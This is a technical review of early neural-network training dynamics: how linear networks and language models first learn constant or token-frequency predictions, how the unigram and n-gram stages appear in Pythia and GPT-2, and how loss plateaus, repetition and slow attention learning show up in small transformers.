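These calculations describe the first steps and the plateau. To follow a whole training run exactly, theorists usually study simpler networks. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, use a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$$

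A single table could compute anything this network can, but the second table changes how the network learns. The loss is squared error, so the best constant answer is the average output.

The network's learning depends on how inputs and outputs vary together in the training data. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this relationship into separate modes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} y_n x_n^\top = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$$

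Each mode links a pattern in the inputs, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern in the outputs, $u_\alpha$. Its singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strong the link is. If the weights start small and the data meet a condition on their symmetry, the modes don't interfere with one another, and the strength $a$ of each one in the network follows

$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

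Here $a_0$ is the starting strength, $d$ measures how much the inputs vary along the mode's input pattern, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The curve is a sigmoid that stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at $s/d$.

The slow start comes from having two layers. The gradient on each layer is multiplied by the strength of the other, so when both are weak, both learn slowly. As they grow, they speed each other up, and the early growth is exponential at a rate of $2s/\tau$. Modes with larger singular values therefore rise sooner. For example, if two modes with $s = 4$ and $s = 1$ both start at 0.001, with $d$ and $\tau$ equal to 1, the stronger mode reaches half its final value at about time 1.04, when the weaker one is still below 1% of its own. The weaker mode reaches half its final value at about 3.45.

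In a one-layer linear network, by contrast, each mode approaches its final value at a rate set by $d$, with no initial delay, so a stronger link between input and output doesn't by itself make the network learn a mode faster.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) place this behaviour in a broader theory in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a function simple if a network could compute it with few units, such as neurons or attention heads. They show that for every point where a narrow network's gradient is zero, a wider network has matching points that compute the same function. These points are often saddles, where the loss is flat at first but falls in some direction. A large network can pass close to a saddle, behave like a small network for a while, then escape and start to use another unit.

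For linear networks trained on squared error, Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much the stages separate. If the weights start at a small scale $\epsilon$, by the time the strongest direction has grown to a normal size, the next has reached only about $\epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the singular values of the two directions. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 0.03 if $s_2$ is half of $s_1$. If $s_2$ is nine tenths of $s_1$, it is about 0.5, and the two stages overlap.

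The order also holds under the noise of training on small batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that a six-layer linear network still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, although each took longer to learn.

The constant answer comes first only if its mode has the largest singular value. For language, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse a table showing which words can follow which contexts. In a small made-up data set about organisms, the strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They argue, again assuming squared error, that a model learns the broader distinction sooner. That distinction is simple, but it is not a constant answer because it depends on the context.

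### What puts the constant mode ahead

Rubruck and colleagues show that a bias term can make a network learn the constant mode first. They treat the bias as an extra entry in each input that always equals 1. Their main task has eight inputs, each a list of eight numbers with a 1 in a different position and 0 elsewhere. The extra entry gives these inputs a 1 in common, which they otherwise lack. With eight inputs, this triples the singular value of the constant mode, so the mode initially grows three times as fast. The bias has this effect even if it starts at zero, because the gradient depends on how the network could change, not on the bias's current value.

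The position of the bias matters too. An output bias changes the answer directly, but the effect of a bias in the input layer has to pass through the next layer's small weights, which slows its growth at first.

Under their main theorem, the constant mode must have the largest singular value if the data meet three conditions. The conditions use the dot product to measure how similar two examples are, once for their inputs and once for their outputs. On both measures, every pair of examples must have positive similarity, and every example must have the same total similarity to the data set. Finally, no other pattern may tie with the constant one.

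Ordinary next-token data don't meet these conditions. If each target is a list with a single 1 for the correct token, two examples with different next tokens have an output similarity of zero. An example's total similarity to the data set is then the number of examples with the same next token, which is far higher for "the" than for a rare word. The totals are equal only if all tokens are equally common, and then there are no frequency differences to learn. Rubruck and colleagues solve one unbalanced case exactly, where one of two examples appears twice as often as the other. To satisfy the conditions, they give the rarer example two labels instead of one, which they admit looks artificial.

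So the theorem doesn't prove that a language model learns token frequencies first. The argument from the shared component of the hidden states supports that claim more directly, because it works for any token frequencies and uses cross-entropy. But it covers only the output layer over a short stretch of training, while the theorem covers all of training in a simpler network.

### Digits, faces and planets

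Rubruck and colleagues then tested whether nonlinear networks behave in the same way. They trained convolutional networks on eight classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each class had a set of labels arranged in three levels, with the top-level labels shared by the most classes. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output for every image, close to the average of the labels. They began to tell the digits apart only later.

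Without bias terms, linear networks skipped the constant stage on the same labels, but convolutional networks still went through it. Rubruck and colleagues suspected that the images themselves provided the shared component. Handwritten digits have a lot in common, such as a dark background with strokes near the middle.

To check, the researchers made an "orthogonal" version of MNIST by copying each class into its own part of a larger image, so that different classes no longer overlapped. Networks without bias terms trained on these images did not move towards the constant answer early on. A single pattern, nearly constant across images, dominated the similarities between ordinary images, but no such pattern dominated in the orthogonal version.

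This is good evidence that shared input features can drive a network to the constant answer. But in the orthogonal images, the position of the digit also reveals its class, which may make the task much easier. Some of the difference between the two versions could therefore come from how quickly the network can learn the right answer rather than from the missing shared component.

Other tests used cross-entropy as well as squared error. In one, a network had to tell apart two digits, one twice as common as the other. In another, a network had to predict 40 attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In both, the outputs moved towards the label frequencies early in training with either loss. The digit test is weaker evidence for cross-entropy than for squared error, because the network's average output was already fairly close to the constant answer when training began.

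The researchers also gave the three-level task to ten people, who learned which three plants belonged to each of eight planets in three daily sessions of about an hour. They saw the correct answer after each attempt and had to repeat the trial until they got it right. The main measure was how often they correctly left out a plant that didn't belong.

Early in training, this score fell for the plants shared by the most planets. People were choosing common plants for planets that didn't have them, as a learner would if it knew the frequencies but not yet the pairings. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without this drop, so the task itself doesn't force the mistake.

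The human results show a similarity in behaviour, but Rubruck and colleagues don't claim to have found its cause. Something in the brain could work like a bias, or the pictures of planets could look alike. An experiment that varied how similar the pictures are could help separate the two explanations.

### From squared error to softmax

The linear theory is harder to extend to cross-entropy because the softmax makes each output depend on all the logits. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, found a special starting point from which they could track the training of a two-layer linear network with a softmax. While the logits are small, each mode follows its own sigmoid curve, as under squared error, but this phase is short, and the modes then affect one another. Learning also slows exponentially as the logits grow, so a network can stay near a partial solution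 for a very long time.

This supports using the linear theory for the earliest stage of training, when the logits are still small. But all the classes in Garrod and colleagues' model are equally common, so uniform guessing is already the best constant answer. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover how a network learns the constant answer, only what it learns afterward.

With unequal frequencies, a softmax model doesn't always pass through the constant answer. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, study a model with a single layer of weights and no bias, in which the typical inputs of different classes have nothing in common. It learns the classes in order of frequency. With $K$ classes, learning a class with share $\pi_i$ takes a time proportional to

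$$t_i \approx \frac{\ln K}{\pi_i}$$

If each class's share of the data is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the tenth most common class takes a hundred times as long to learn as the most common one. Before the model learns the first class, the loss stays near $\ln K$, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among the $K$ classes.

In the noiseless version of the model, class frequency affects only how quickly the model learns each class. Examples from one class have no effect on the predictions for another, so the model learns to recognise the most common class first but never predicts it for every input. This is expected with orthogonal digits, which have no shared component through which a common label could affect the predictions for other inputs.

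In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) study a setting closer to language models. They examine embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, in networks trained with cross-entropy from small initial weights. Early in training, a token's embedding reflects which answers tend to go with that token, regardless of the tokens around it. Relationships that involve more of the context appear later, for a reason similar to the one for the two-layer network. A relationship among several tokens affects the gradient through a product of several embeddings, and when the embeddings are small, their product is much smaller.

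Yao and colleagues extend the analysis to attention and find support for it in a real language-model training run. But even their simplest statistic depends on one input token, so it is a step beyond the constant answer.

*Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (November 2026) studies models that predict the next token from the current one, using vectors much shorter than the vocabulary. It proves that, under assumptions about the data, gradient descent with small random disturbances and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) reaches predictions close to the best possible. Training in this setting therefore doesn't stay at a poor constant answer, but the theorem doesn't cover what the model learns along the way.

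In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found a complication at the very start of training. When they trained image classifiers from extremely small weights, accuracy rose, fell sharply and recovered much later. During the first rise, the loss hardly moved and the network's outputs were still tiny, but the correct class often scored slightly higher than the others. Then a few modes outgrew the rest. A small network trained on MNIST predicted fewer classes around the time accuracy was lowest. For one artificial task, they prove that accuracy can approach 100%, collapse to zero and return to 100%.

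Networks trained with cross-entropy showed the same dip, including networks without biases. Larger initial weights weakened or eliminated it. The dip isn't always a return to the constant answer, because other modes can take over. But it does show that a network can contain usable information about its input before that information noticeably affects the loss. The claim that the constant answer comes first therefore means that it is the first thing to lower the loss.

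The optimiser also affects how strongly early training favours the constant answer. Most of this theory assumes plain gradient descent, but Raschka's run used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. In the stall example with hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), AdamW's first step would move the weights for the shared component and those for the weather by about the same amount. The shared component would then change the logit for "0" ten times as much as the weather does, instead of fifty times. Gusev and colleagues likewise saw a smaller drop in accuracy with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, than with plain gradient descent, though they did not compare optimisers systematically.

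## The word-frequency stage in language models

The theory predicts that a language model will match token frequencies before it makes much use of context, but none of the proofs covers a full transformer trained on ordinary text. Researchers can test the prediction directly by running each training checkpoint on unseen text and comparing its probabilities with the unigram distribution.

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) studied four language models with 37 to 109 million parameters. At about 200 points in training, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and three references: uniform guessing, the unigram distribution, and a bigram model, which predicts a token only from the token next to it. Two of the models were transformers: a version of GPT-2, and BERT, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.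 The other two were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. One of the LSTMs also used the text on both sides.

All four models started near uniform guessing, moved towards the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. As they left it, they kept approaching the bigram model, and later they moved away from that too. The unigram stage was clearest in the LSTMs.

As any model gets better at predicting text, its predictions may drift towards the token frequencies, because common tokens are often correct. Chang and Bergen point out that this alone can't explain why the models later moved away from those frequencies while their predictions kept improving.

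### Why "lollipop" became harder to predict

Early in training, the LSTM's loss on the word "lollipop" rose above its level under random guessing, even though the model was improving overall.

Random guessing in this vocabulary gives every token a probability of about 1 in 30,000, which is a loss of 10.3 nats. If a word appears once in every million tokens, a model that has learned the frequencies gives it a probability of one in a million, which is a loss of 13.8 nats. The model's loss is higher than that of random guessing on every token rarer than 1 in 30,000.

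With the Zipf frequencies that Liu used for 50,304 tokens, only the 4,400 or so most common tokens have a larger share than uniform guessing would give them. Learning the frequencies therefore raises the loss on the other 91% of the vocabulary. But these rarer tokens make up only about a fifth of the text, so the average loss still falls.

Chang and Bergen also recorded when each of 611 words was "learned", meaning that the loss on it had fallen halfway from random guessing to its eventual minimum. Frequency alone explained more than 90% of the variation in these times, compared with about 1% of the variation in when children learn words. Part of this effect comes from the definition of "learned". The LSTM counted as having learned "for" once it gave the word a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" is more common than that in English, so a model could pass the threshold while ignoring its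 input. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that more recent models also learn rare tokens much later than common ones.

### The same sequence in 1,418 checkpoints

The broadest evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which covers 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each training run separately. The largest group was Pythia, a set of open transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. Others were versions of GPT-2 trained on a different collection of web text.

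Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models, six each of the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The researchers trained all 18 on the same text, and used the same text order for models with the same random seed.

The researchers tested the models on about 78,000 words, each in a different sentence from the web that did not appear in the training text. For each word, they compared the model's log probability with estimates based on counts in the training text. An n-gram estimate uses the preceding $n-1$ words, so a unigram estimate uses none and a 5-gram estimate uses four. If the training text didn't contain the full sequence, they dropped the earliest word, tried again and multiplied the result by 0.4.

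In every group of models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the one with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. Correlations with shorter n-grams fell as those with longer ones rose. From step 80 onwards, the 18 small models' predictions had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another at each step, even across architectures. This suggests that attention doesn't cause this order. Michaelov and colleagues think the next-token task itself may be the main cause. However, their Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for larger sizes comes only from transformers.

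### What "98% of the variance" means

Michaelov and colleagues then tried to reproduce each model's log probabilities from three simple quantities. For a word $w$ in context $c$, they fitted

$$\ln p_{\text{model}}(w \mid c) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p_1(w) + \beta_5 \ln p_5(w \mid c) + \beta_s\, s(w, c)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_5$ are the unigram and 5-gram estimates, and $s$ measures how similar the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The weights $\beta$ are refitted at every checkpoint. If a model always output the unigram distribution, $\beta_1$ would be 1, the other weights would be 0, and the formula would explain all the variance.

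The formula fit best during a brief stage early in training, when the weight on word frequency peaked. At that point, it explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit worsened sharply afterwards, but it levelled off in the smaller models and never fell below 50%, even in the largest.

The formula can fit well even when the model's probabilities are wrong, because it can stretch and shift the estimates. Suppose a model of the umbrella stall always gives "0", "1", "2" and "5" probabilities of 33%, 28%, 23% and 16%, which are what sampling from the true shares at a temperature of 2 would produce. The model's loss is 1.305 nats instead of 1.280, but its log probabilities are an exact linear function of the logs of the true shares, so word frequency would explain 100% of the variance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*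 (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives the same reason for preferring the Kullback–Leibler divergence to correlations.

The unexplained 2% of the variance can also matter. If a model's log probabilities vary as much as Zipf frequencies do, their standard deviation is about 3.3 nats. The unexplained part then corresponds to a typical error of 0.46 nats, or a factor of about 1.6 in a word's probability.

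A model can be using context even when its correlation with word frequency peaks. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times and sampled continuations at a temperature of 0.3. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. A model that predicted the same token probabilities in every context would produce similar output. If those probabilities followed Zipf's law, the three most common tokens would make up 98% of the output at that temperature.

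The correlation between the model's probabilities and unigram frequencies peaked around step 1,000. By then, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". A model that gave the same probabilities in every context would almost never produce that phrase at so low a temperature, because it would rarely sample the word "first". Even at this peak, then, the model was already using the preceding words.

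### Does the model compute n-grams?

In all of these comparisons, two sets of predictions can agree without coming from the same method. A model that had learned some grammar would often agree with bigram counts, because the counts reflect grammar too.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether Pythia checkpoints rely on token frequencies alone. They drew tokens at random according to their frequencies in Pythia's training text, which produced sequences with the right mix of tokens but no grammar or meaning, and measured each checkpoint's loss on them. Removing the word order shouldn't hurt a model that uses only token frequencies, but a model that relies on word order will predict patterns that aren't there, so its loss will be higher.

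The loss on the random text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000, while the models kept getting better at predicting real text. The low point came later on text drawn from a bigram model, which keeps the links between neighbouring tokens.

After step 1,000, the loss on random text fell again in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from the text it is given. Later checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had lower loss further into a random sequence, as they would if they were detecting that the tokens were in no particular order. Early checkpoints had the same loss at every position, so in-context learning does not explain their low loss.

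This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the early models performed almost as well without the word order. It doesn't show how they produced their probabilities. This hardly matters for the unigram stage, since a model whose output matches the token frequencies in every context gives the same probabilities every time, whatever happens inside it. How models produce their probabilities for longer sequences is a more open question. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies that found transformer neurons and circuits that respond to particular n-grams, but their own results concern only the models' outputs.

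### Small models stay closer to word frequency

After the peak, the weight on word frequency fell in every model that Michaelov and colleagues studied, but it fell less in small models. The weight on 5-grams rose more in large models. The researchers suggest that small models may lack the capacity to make full use of longer contexts and so rely more on simple statistics.

The largest models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram estimates alone would predict, which Michaelov and colleagues describe as overweighting. Some of this extra probability may be good prediction, though. Many five-word sequences are too rare for their counts to be reliable, and in those cases even a perfect predictor's probabilities would partly match the word's overall frequency. To measure the error, researchers would need the true probabilities, which nobody knows for natural text.

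This lasting pull is very different from a constant answer. Suppose a model of the stall gives 80% weight to the right probabilities for the day's weather and 20% to the overall shares. It gives "0" a probability of 64% on dry days and 16% on wet ones, where the true values are 70% and 10%. Its loss is 1.067 nats, compared with 1.054 for a perfect model and 1.280 for the best constant answer. The model leans towards the overall shares but still achieves about 94% of the reduction in loss possible from using the weather.

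A model also retains information about token frequency after its output has moved away from the unigram distribution. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear formulas to predict token frequencies from the hidden states of two Pythia models, and the formulas kept working well long after the models' predictions had stopped resembling those frequencies.

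In finished models, common tokens also dominate the predictions extracted from the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes tests with a probe, a small add-on trained to turn an intermediate hidden state into a prediction. The pattern remained even when the researchers cut the most frequent token's influence on the probe's training by a factor of 1,000, to check whether the probe favoured common tokens because it saw them so often. The paper concludes that the pattern reflects how little information the early layers contain, which is what the theory would predict.

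*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that OPT, a family of models from Meta, passes through an early bigram stage, and that misleading word pairs at that stage cause some lasting grammatical errors. For the test sentence "Patrick is irritating to talk to", word counts favoured a competing wording with "about" by 649 to 1. Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by changing those word pairs in the training text and checking whether the errors disappear.

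### When the stage begins and ends

In Pythia, the unigram stage ends very early in training. Fehlauer and colleagues compared models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with five training runs at each size that differed only in their random seeds. Until about step 16, the models guessed almost uniformly. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions moved to the unigram distribution and became much more alike. From step 256 to about step 2,000, the models began to use context and their predictions diverged, although the loss kept falling in every run.

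Runs that approach the optimal constant solution must become more similar because there is only one such solution. Different runs then seem to find different ways, out of many, to begin using context. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

Other measurements give similar times for Pythia, while the GPT-2 runs took more steps but far fewer tokens:

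| Study | Models | Closest to token frequencies | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about step 1,000 | 33 million |
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion | steps 64 to 256 | 130 to 500 million |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Pythia, 14 to 410 million | about step 256 | 500 million |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million | step 256 | 500 million |
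| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion | step 128 | 260 million |

These times are approximate, because each early Pythia checkpoint has trained for twice as many steps as the one before. In each case, the closest match came within the first 0.2% of training. The timing doesn't carry over from one kind of run to another, whether it is measured in steps or tokens. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally went through the stages sooner, but the larger of their two GPT-2 models went through them later.

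The timing may also depend on warm-up, the period at the start of training when developers gradually raise the learning rate from near zero. Fehlauer and colleagues think the small learning rate may explain why so little changed before step 16. But when Belrose and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with an extended warm-up of 14,300 steps, the overall shape of the curves did not change consistently.

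The hidden states change during this period too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the last hidden states vary in. They split the variance into shares $v_i$ along perpendicular directions and computed the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i v_i \ln v_i\Big)$$

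The effective rank is 4 when four directions hold equal shares of the variance, but only 1.18 when one holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each. In Pythia and in OLMo-2, another family of open models, the effective rank dropped quickly during warm-up. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match n-gram counts, and later shrank again as the models improved at tasks that need longer contexts.

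The early drop is a form of representation collapse and is consistent with a stage in which the output hardly depends on context, but it doesn't prove that the output is constant. The calculation subtracts the average hidden state, so it leaves out the shared component that can act as a bias. It measures how the remaining differences are spread, but not their size or their effect on the logits.

Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model with a softmax, but only when some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions. In the small model, the common classes separated from one another first, and the rare ones separated much later.

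The loss curve alone gives a misleading idea of when the unigram stage ends. A language model's loss typically falls steeply, then declines slowly for a long time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, found that GPT-2 Small's loss fell from about 10 to about 4.0 in the first 1,000 steps and only slowly after that. Liu estimates that token frequencies alone can lower the loss only to about 7.6. More than half of the steep fall must therefore have come from using context, so the model had stopped making the same prediction in every context well before the steep fall ended.

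After learning token frequencies, a model next learns mostly which token tends to follow which. In a small transformer described in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), predictions most closely matched these bigram statistics at about step 900, when the loss on that measure was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible. Information about a token's position and common phrases of three or more tokens became important only later.

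## Repetition and plateaus in small transformers

Nobody knows exactly which earlier words a model should attend to in ordinary text, so it is hard to say what holds a language model back early in training. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers on puzzles with known answers. Their models kept repeating the same number while the loss hardly moved, and they mainly lacked a useful attention pattern.

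### A puzzle with a plateau

In the main puzzle, the moving-window sum, the model reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, then a separator, and has to write 16 more numbers. The first output is a copy of the first input. Each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input in the same position and the one before it. With four numbers instead of 16, the inputs 5, 14, 9, 3 give the outputs 5, 2, 6, 12. The 2 is the remainder when 5 + 14 = 19 is divided by 17, the 6 comes from 14 + 9 = 23 in the same way, and the 12 is 9 + 3.

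The model has one layer with a single attention head, which copies information between positions. At each position, the head gives every token so far a score and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately, so only attention can bring together the two numbers in a sum. Most transformers apply a softmax to attention scores, but Gopalani and Hu left it out of their main experiments because earlier work had suggested it could cause plateaus by making gradients vanish.

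Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising answers. The loss plateaued at a high value for a long time, then dropped suddenly as accuracy rose sharply.

During the plateau, the model got the first output right, which only requires copying, and most of the others wrong. If it guessed the other 15 at random, its accuracy would be about 12%. Models also found partial solutions to other puzzles. One that added two numbers of up to four digits first learned the final carry, which is always 0 or 1. Another, which had to rearrange a list in a given order, first wrote the right numbers in the wrong order.

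### What the model printed during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu measured repetition by counting how often an output equals the next one. For $n$ outputs with $m$ such matches, the repetition frequency is

$$\rho = \frac{m}{n-1}$$

Repetition frequency is the fraction of neighbouring output pairs that match, so the outputs 5, 2, 2, 2 have a repetition frequency of two thirds. Under greedy decoding, the model's repetition frequency was low before training and rose to about 0.8 within about 50 steps. In the correct answers, it is only about 0.06.

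Token frequencies explain very little of the repetition. Among the sums, 0 is the most common answer, at 6.25%, and each of the other 16 answers appears 5.86% of the time. Matching these frequencies instead of guessing uniformly would lower the loss by only about 0.0001 nats. A model that can't yet do the sums does best by giving all 17 answers nearly equal probabilities, and greedy decoding then prints whichever is slightly more probable. If the hidden states are similar at every position, that is likely to be the same number each time.

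The average cosine similarity between hidden states at different output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95 early in training. The vectors leaving the attention layer were nearly parallel, unlike those entering it, and also grew much longer. This would happen if attention added a large, almost identical vector at every position, similar to the shared component that lets a model without an output bias learn token frequencies.

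The plateau, repetition and collapse also appeared in models with two to six layers or several attention heads, and in models trained with plain gradient descent. Adding the softmax back made the plateau longer. In the deeper models, the collapse was mild in the early layers and nearly complete in the last one.

### Testing whether attention is the bottleneck

In this puzzle, each sum needs exactly two inputs, so the correct attention pattern is known. Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the model's attention followed it:

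$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the score from position $i$ to token $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of correct pairs. The measure rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. The model was improving during the plateau between steps 50 and 150, even though the loss barely fell, because attention progress increased noticeably and repetition and similarity declined.

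To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers changed it directly. In some runs, they multiplied the scores in $\Omega$ by a constant throughout training. In others, they froze weights taken from a fully trained model and trained the remaining layers from scratch.

| Change | Similarity between hidden states | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | peaks at about 0.95 | long |
| Correct scores multiplied by 10 | peaks at about 0.6, very briefly | shorter |
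| Correct scores multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 | stays high for longer | longer |
| Trained weights for the attention scores | reaches about 0.45 | almost none |
| All trained attention weights | reaches about 0.15 | almost none |
| Trained MLP or embeddings | still collapses | long |

Strengthening the correct scores also worked when Gopalani and Hu started partway through the plateau, at step 25, 50 or 75. The similarity dropped immediately, and the model then repeated itself less and solved the puzzle sooner.

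Changing the attention while keeping the puzzle and the loss the same gives much better evidence of cause than the timing alone. Weak attention to the right inputs prolongs both the plateau and the collapse, and supplying good attention nearly removes them. The helpful changes give the model part of the answer, because they show it which inputs to add. But supplying a trained MLP also gives it part of the answer, and that made little difference.

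The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the trained attention weights came with the embeddings trained with them, and a trained MLP may be of little use without its original embeddings. The experiments also don't show that parallel hidden states slow learning, since the collapse and the plateau could both result from attention that doesn't yet focus on the right inputs. Researchers could test for a causal effect by pushing the hidden states apart without improving attention and checking whether the plateau gets shorter.

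### When the data contain no repeats

A model might repeat itself because it learns the occasional repeats in its training data and produces them too often. Gopalani and Hu tested this with a prefix-sum puzzle, in which each output is the running total of the inputs, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For example, the inputs 5, 14, 9, 3 give 5, 2, 11, 14. Because every input is between 1 and 16, each output differs from the one before it.

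The model's repetition frequency did not rise much on this puzzle. Instead, the model kept returning to a few numbers without putting the same one twice in a row. To measure this, Gopalani and Hu used sequence entropy:

$$\text{sequence entropy} = -\sum_v s_v \ln s_v$$

where $s_v$ is the share of the outputs in one sequence that equal $v$. The outputs 2, 9, 2, 9 have a repetition frequency of zero but an entropy of only 0.69, compared with 1.39 for four different numbers. Early in training, the entropy of the model's outputs fell far below that of the correct answers, and the similarity between hidden states reached 0.8.

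A similar narrowing occurred when the training data had no consecutive repeats to copy, so exaggerated repeats can't be the whole explanation. The data do seem to affect the form the narrowing takes, since the model largely avoided consecutive repeats in that case.

Repetitive sequences are also easy to learn. When all 16 correct outputs were copies of the first input, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single gradient step raised the similarity to about 0.5. The share of outputs equal to the model's own first output soon passed 0.9, though the number it repeated could be wrong. Gopalani and Hu think this ease probably explains the repetition in other puzzles. However, the copying puzzle rewards repetition, so it can't show why a model would repeat itself when repetition is wrong.

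### Repeating a token and ignoring the input

A model that has mastered the copying puzzle prints one number 16 times, but which number it prints depends on the input. Repetition within a sequence is therefore different from giving the same answer to every input. Three imaginary models, each tested on two inputs, show how far apart they can be:

| Output for the first input | Output for the second input | Repetition frequency | Sequence entropy | Depends on the input? |
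|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 5, 2, 6, 12 | 5, 2, 6, 12 | 0 | 1.39 | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

Neither measure can distinguish the first model from the third. The cosine similarity that Gopalani and Hu report has the same limitation, because it compares positions within one sequence and then averages over sequences. All three measures detect repetition or collapse within a sequence, but they don't detect whether a model gives the same answer for every sequence.

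On the moving-window sum, the model's output was not fully constant, since its first output depended on the first input. The repetition frequency would be 0.8 whether its later outputs were the same for every input sequence or different for each.

In another puzzle, the model has to count how often each input number appears in the sequence. Here it may come closer to giving the same answer for every sequence. Early in training, nearly 100% of its outputs were repeats. The most common correct answer is 2, at 37%, so a model that had learned only the answer frequencies would output only 2s under greedy decoding. But a model that output only 3s for one sequence and only 1s for another would have the same repetition frequency.

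In large language models, the two conditions probably occur together for a time. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 questions from a science test to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had each write eight tokens per question. The average similarity between the hidden states for those tokens rose from 0.4 to 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. For many questions, the model repeated one token, such as a newline. The same token followed many different questions, which suggests that the output depended little on the question, as it would in the unigram stage.

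Repeated tokens can't be the main reason the hidden states are similar. Under greedy decoding, they could increase the similarity because each one becomes input for the next prediction, but the similarity was about as high when the program sampled tokens at random. OLMo-2 7B had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its earliest available checkpoint, and 0.43 at step 600.

Li and colleagues compared the last hidden states of many different texts and found that effective rank across these inputs dropped early in training. Their early checkpoints also produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt.

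### Why attention is slow to learn

Gopalani and Hu left open why attention takes so long to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a simpler task. A model reads $T$ random vectors, each a list of $d$ numbers, and has to multiply the last one by a fixed table of weights. It must learn both the table and that only the last vector matters.

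At first, the model attends equally to all the vectors, so the relevant one makes up only $1/T$ of the mixture that reaches the output weights. These weights therefore learn slowly. Attention starts even more slowly, because focusing on the right vector doesn't help until the output weights can use it. Let $w$ measure the progress of the output weights, and let $a$ be the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Near the start of training,

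$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

Both quantities start at zero, so at first only $w$ grows. With time in units of $T\sqrt d$, $w$ is 0.1 and $a$ is only 0.005 at time 0.1. By time 1, they are about 1.18 and 0.54. Each then speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly. In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to $T\sqrt d$, so doubling the sequence length doubled the plateau. Two-layer transformers also had longer plateaus with longer sequences and larger vectors, though the exact rates differed.

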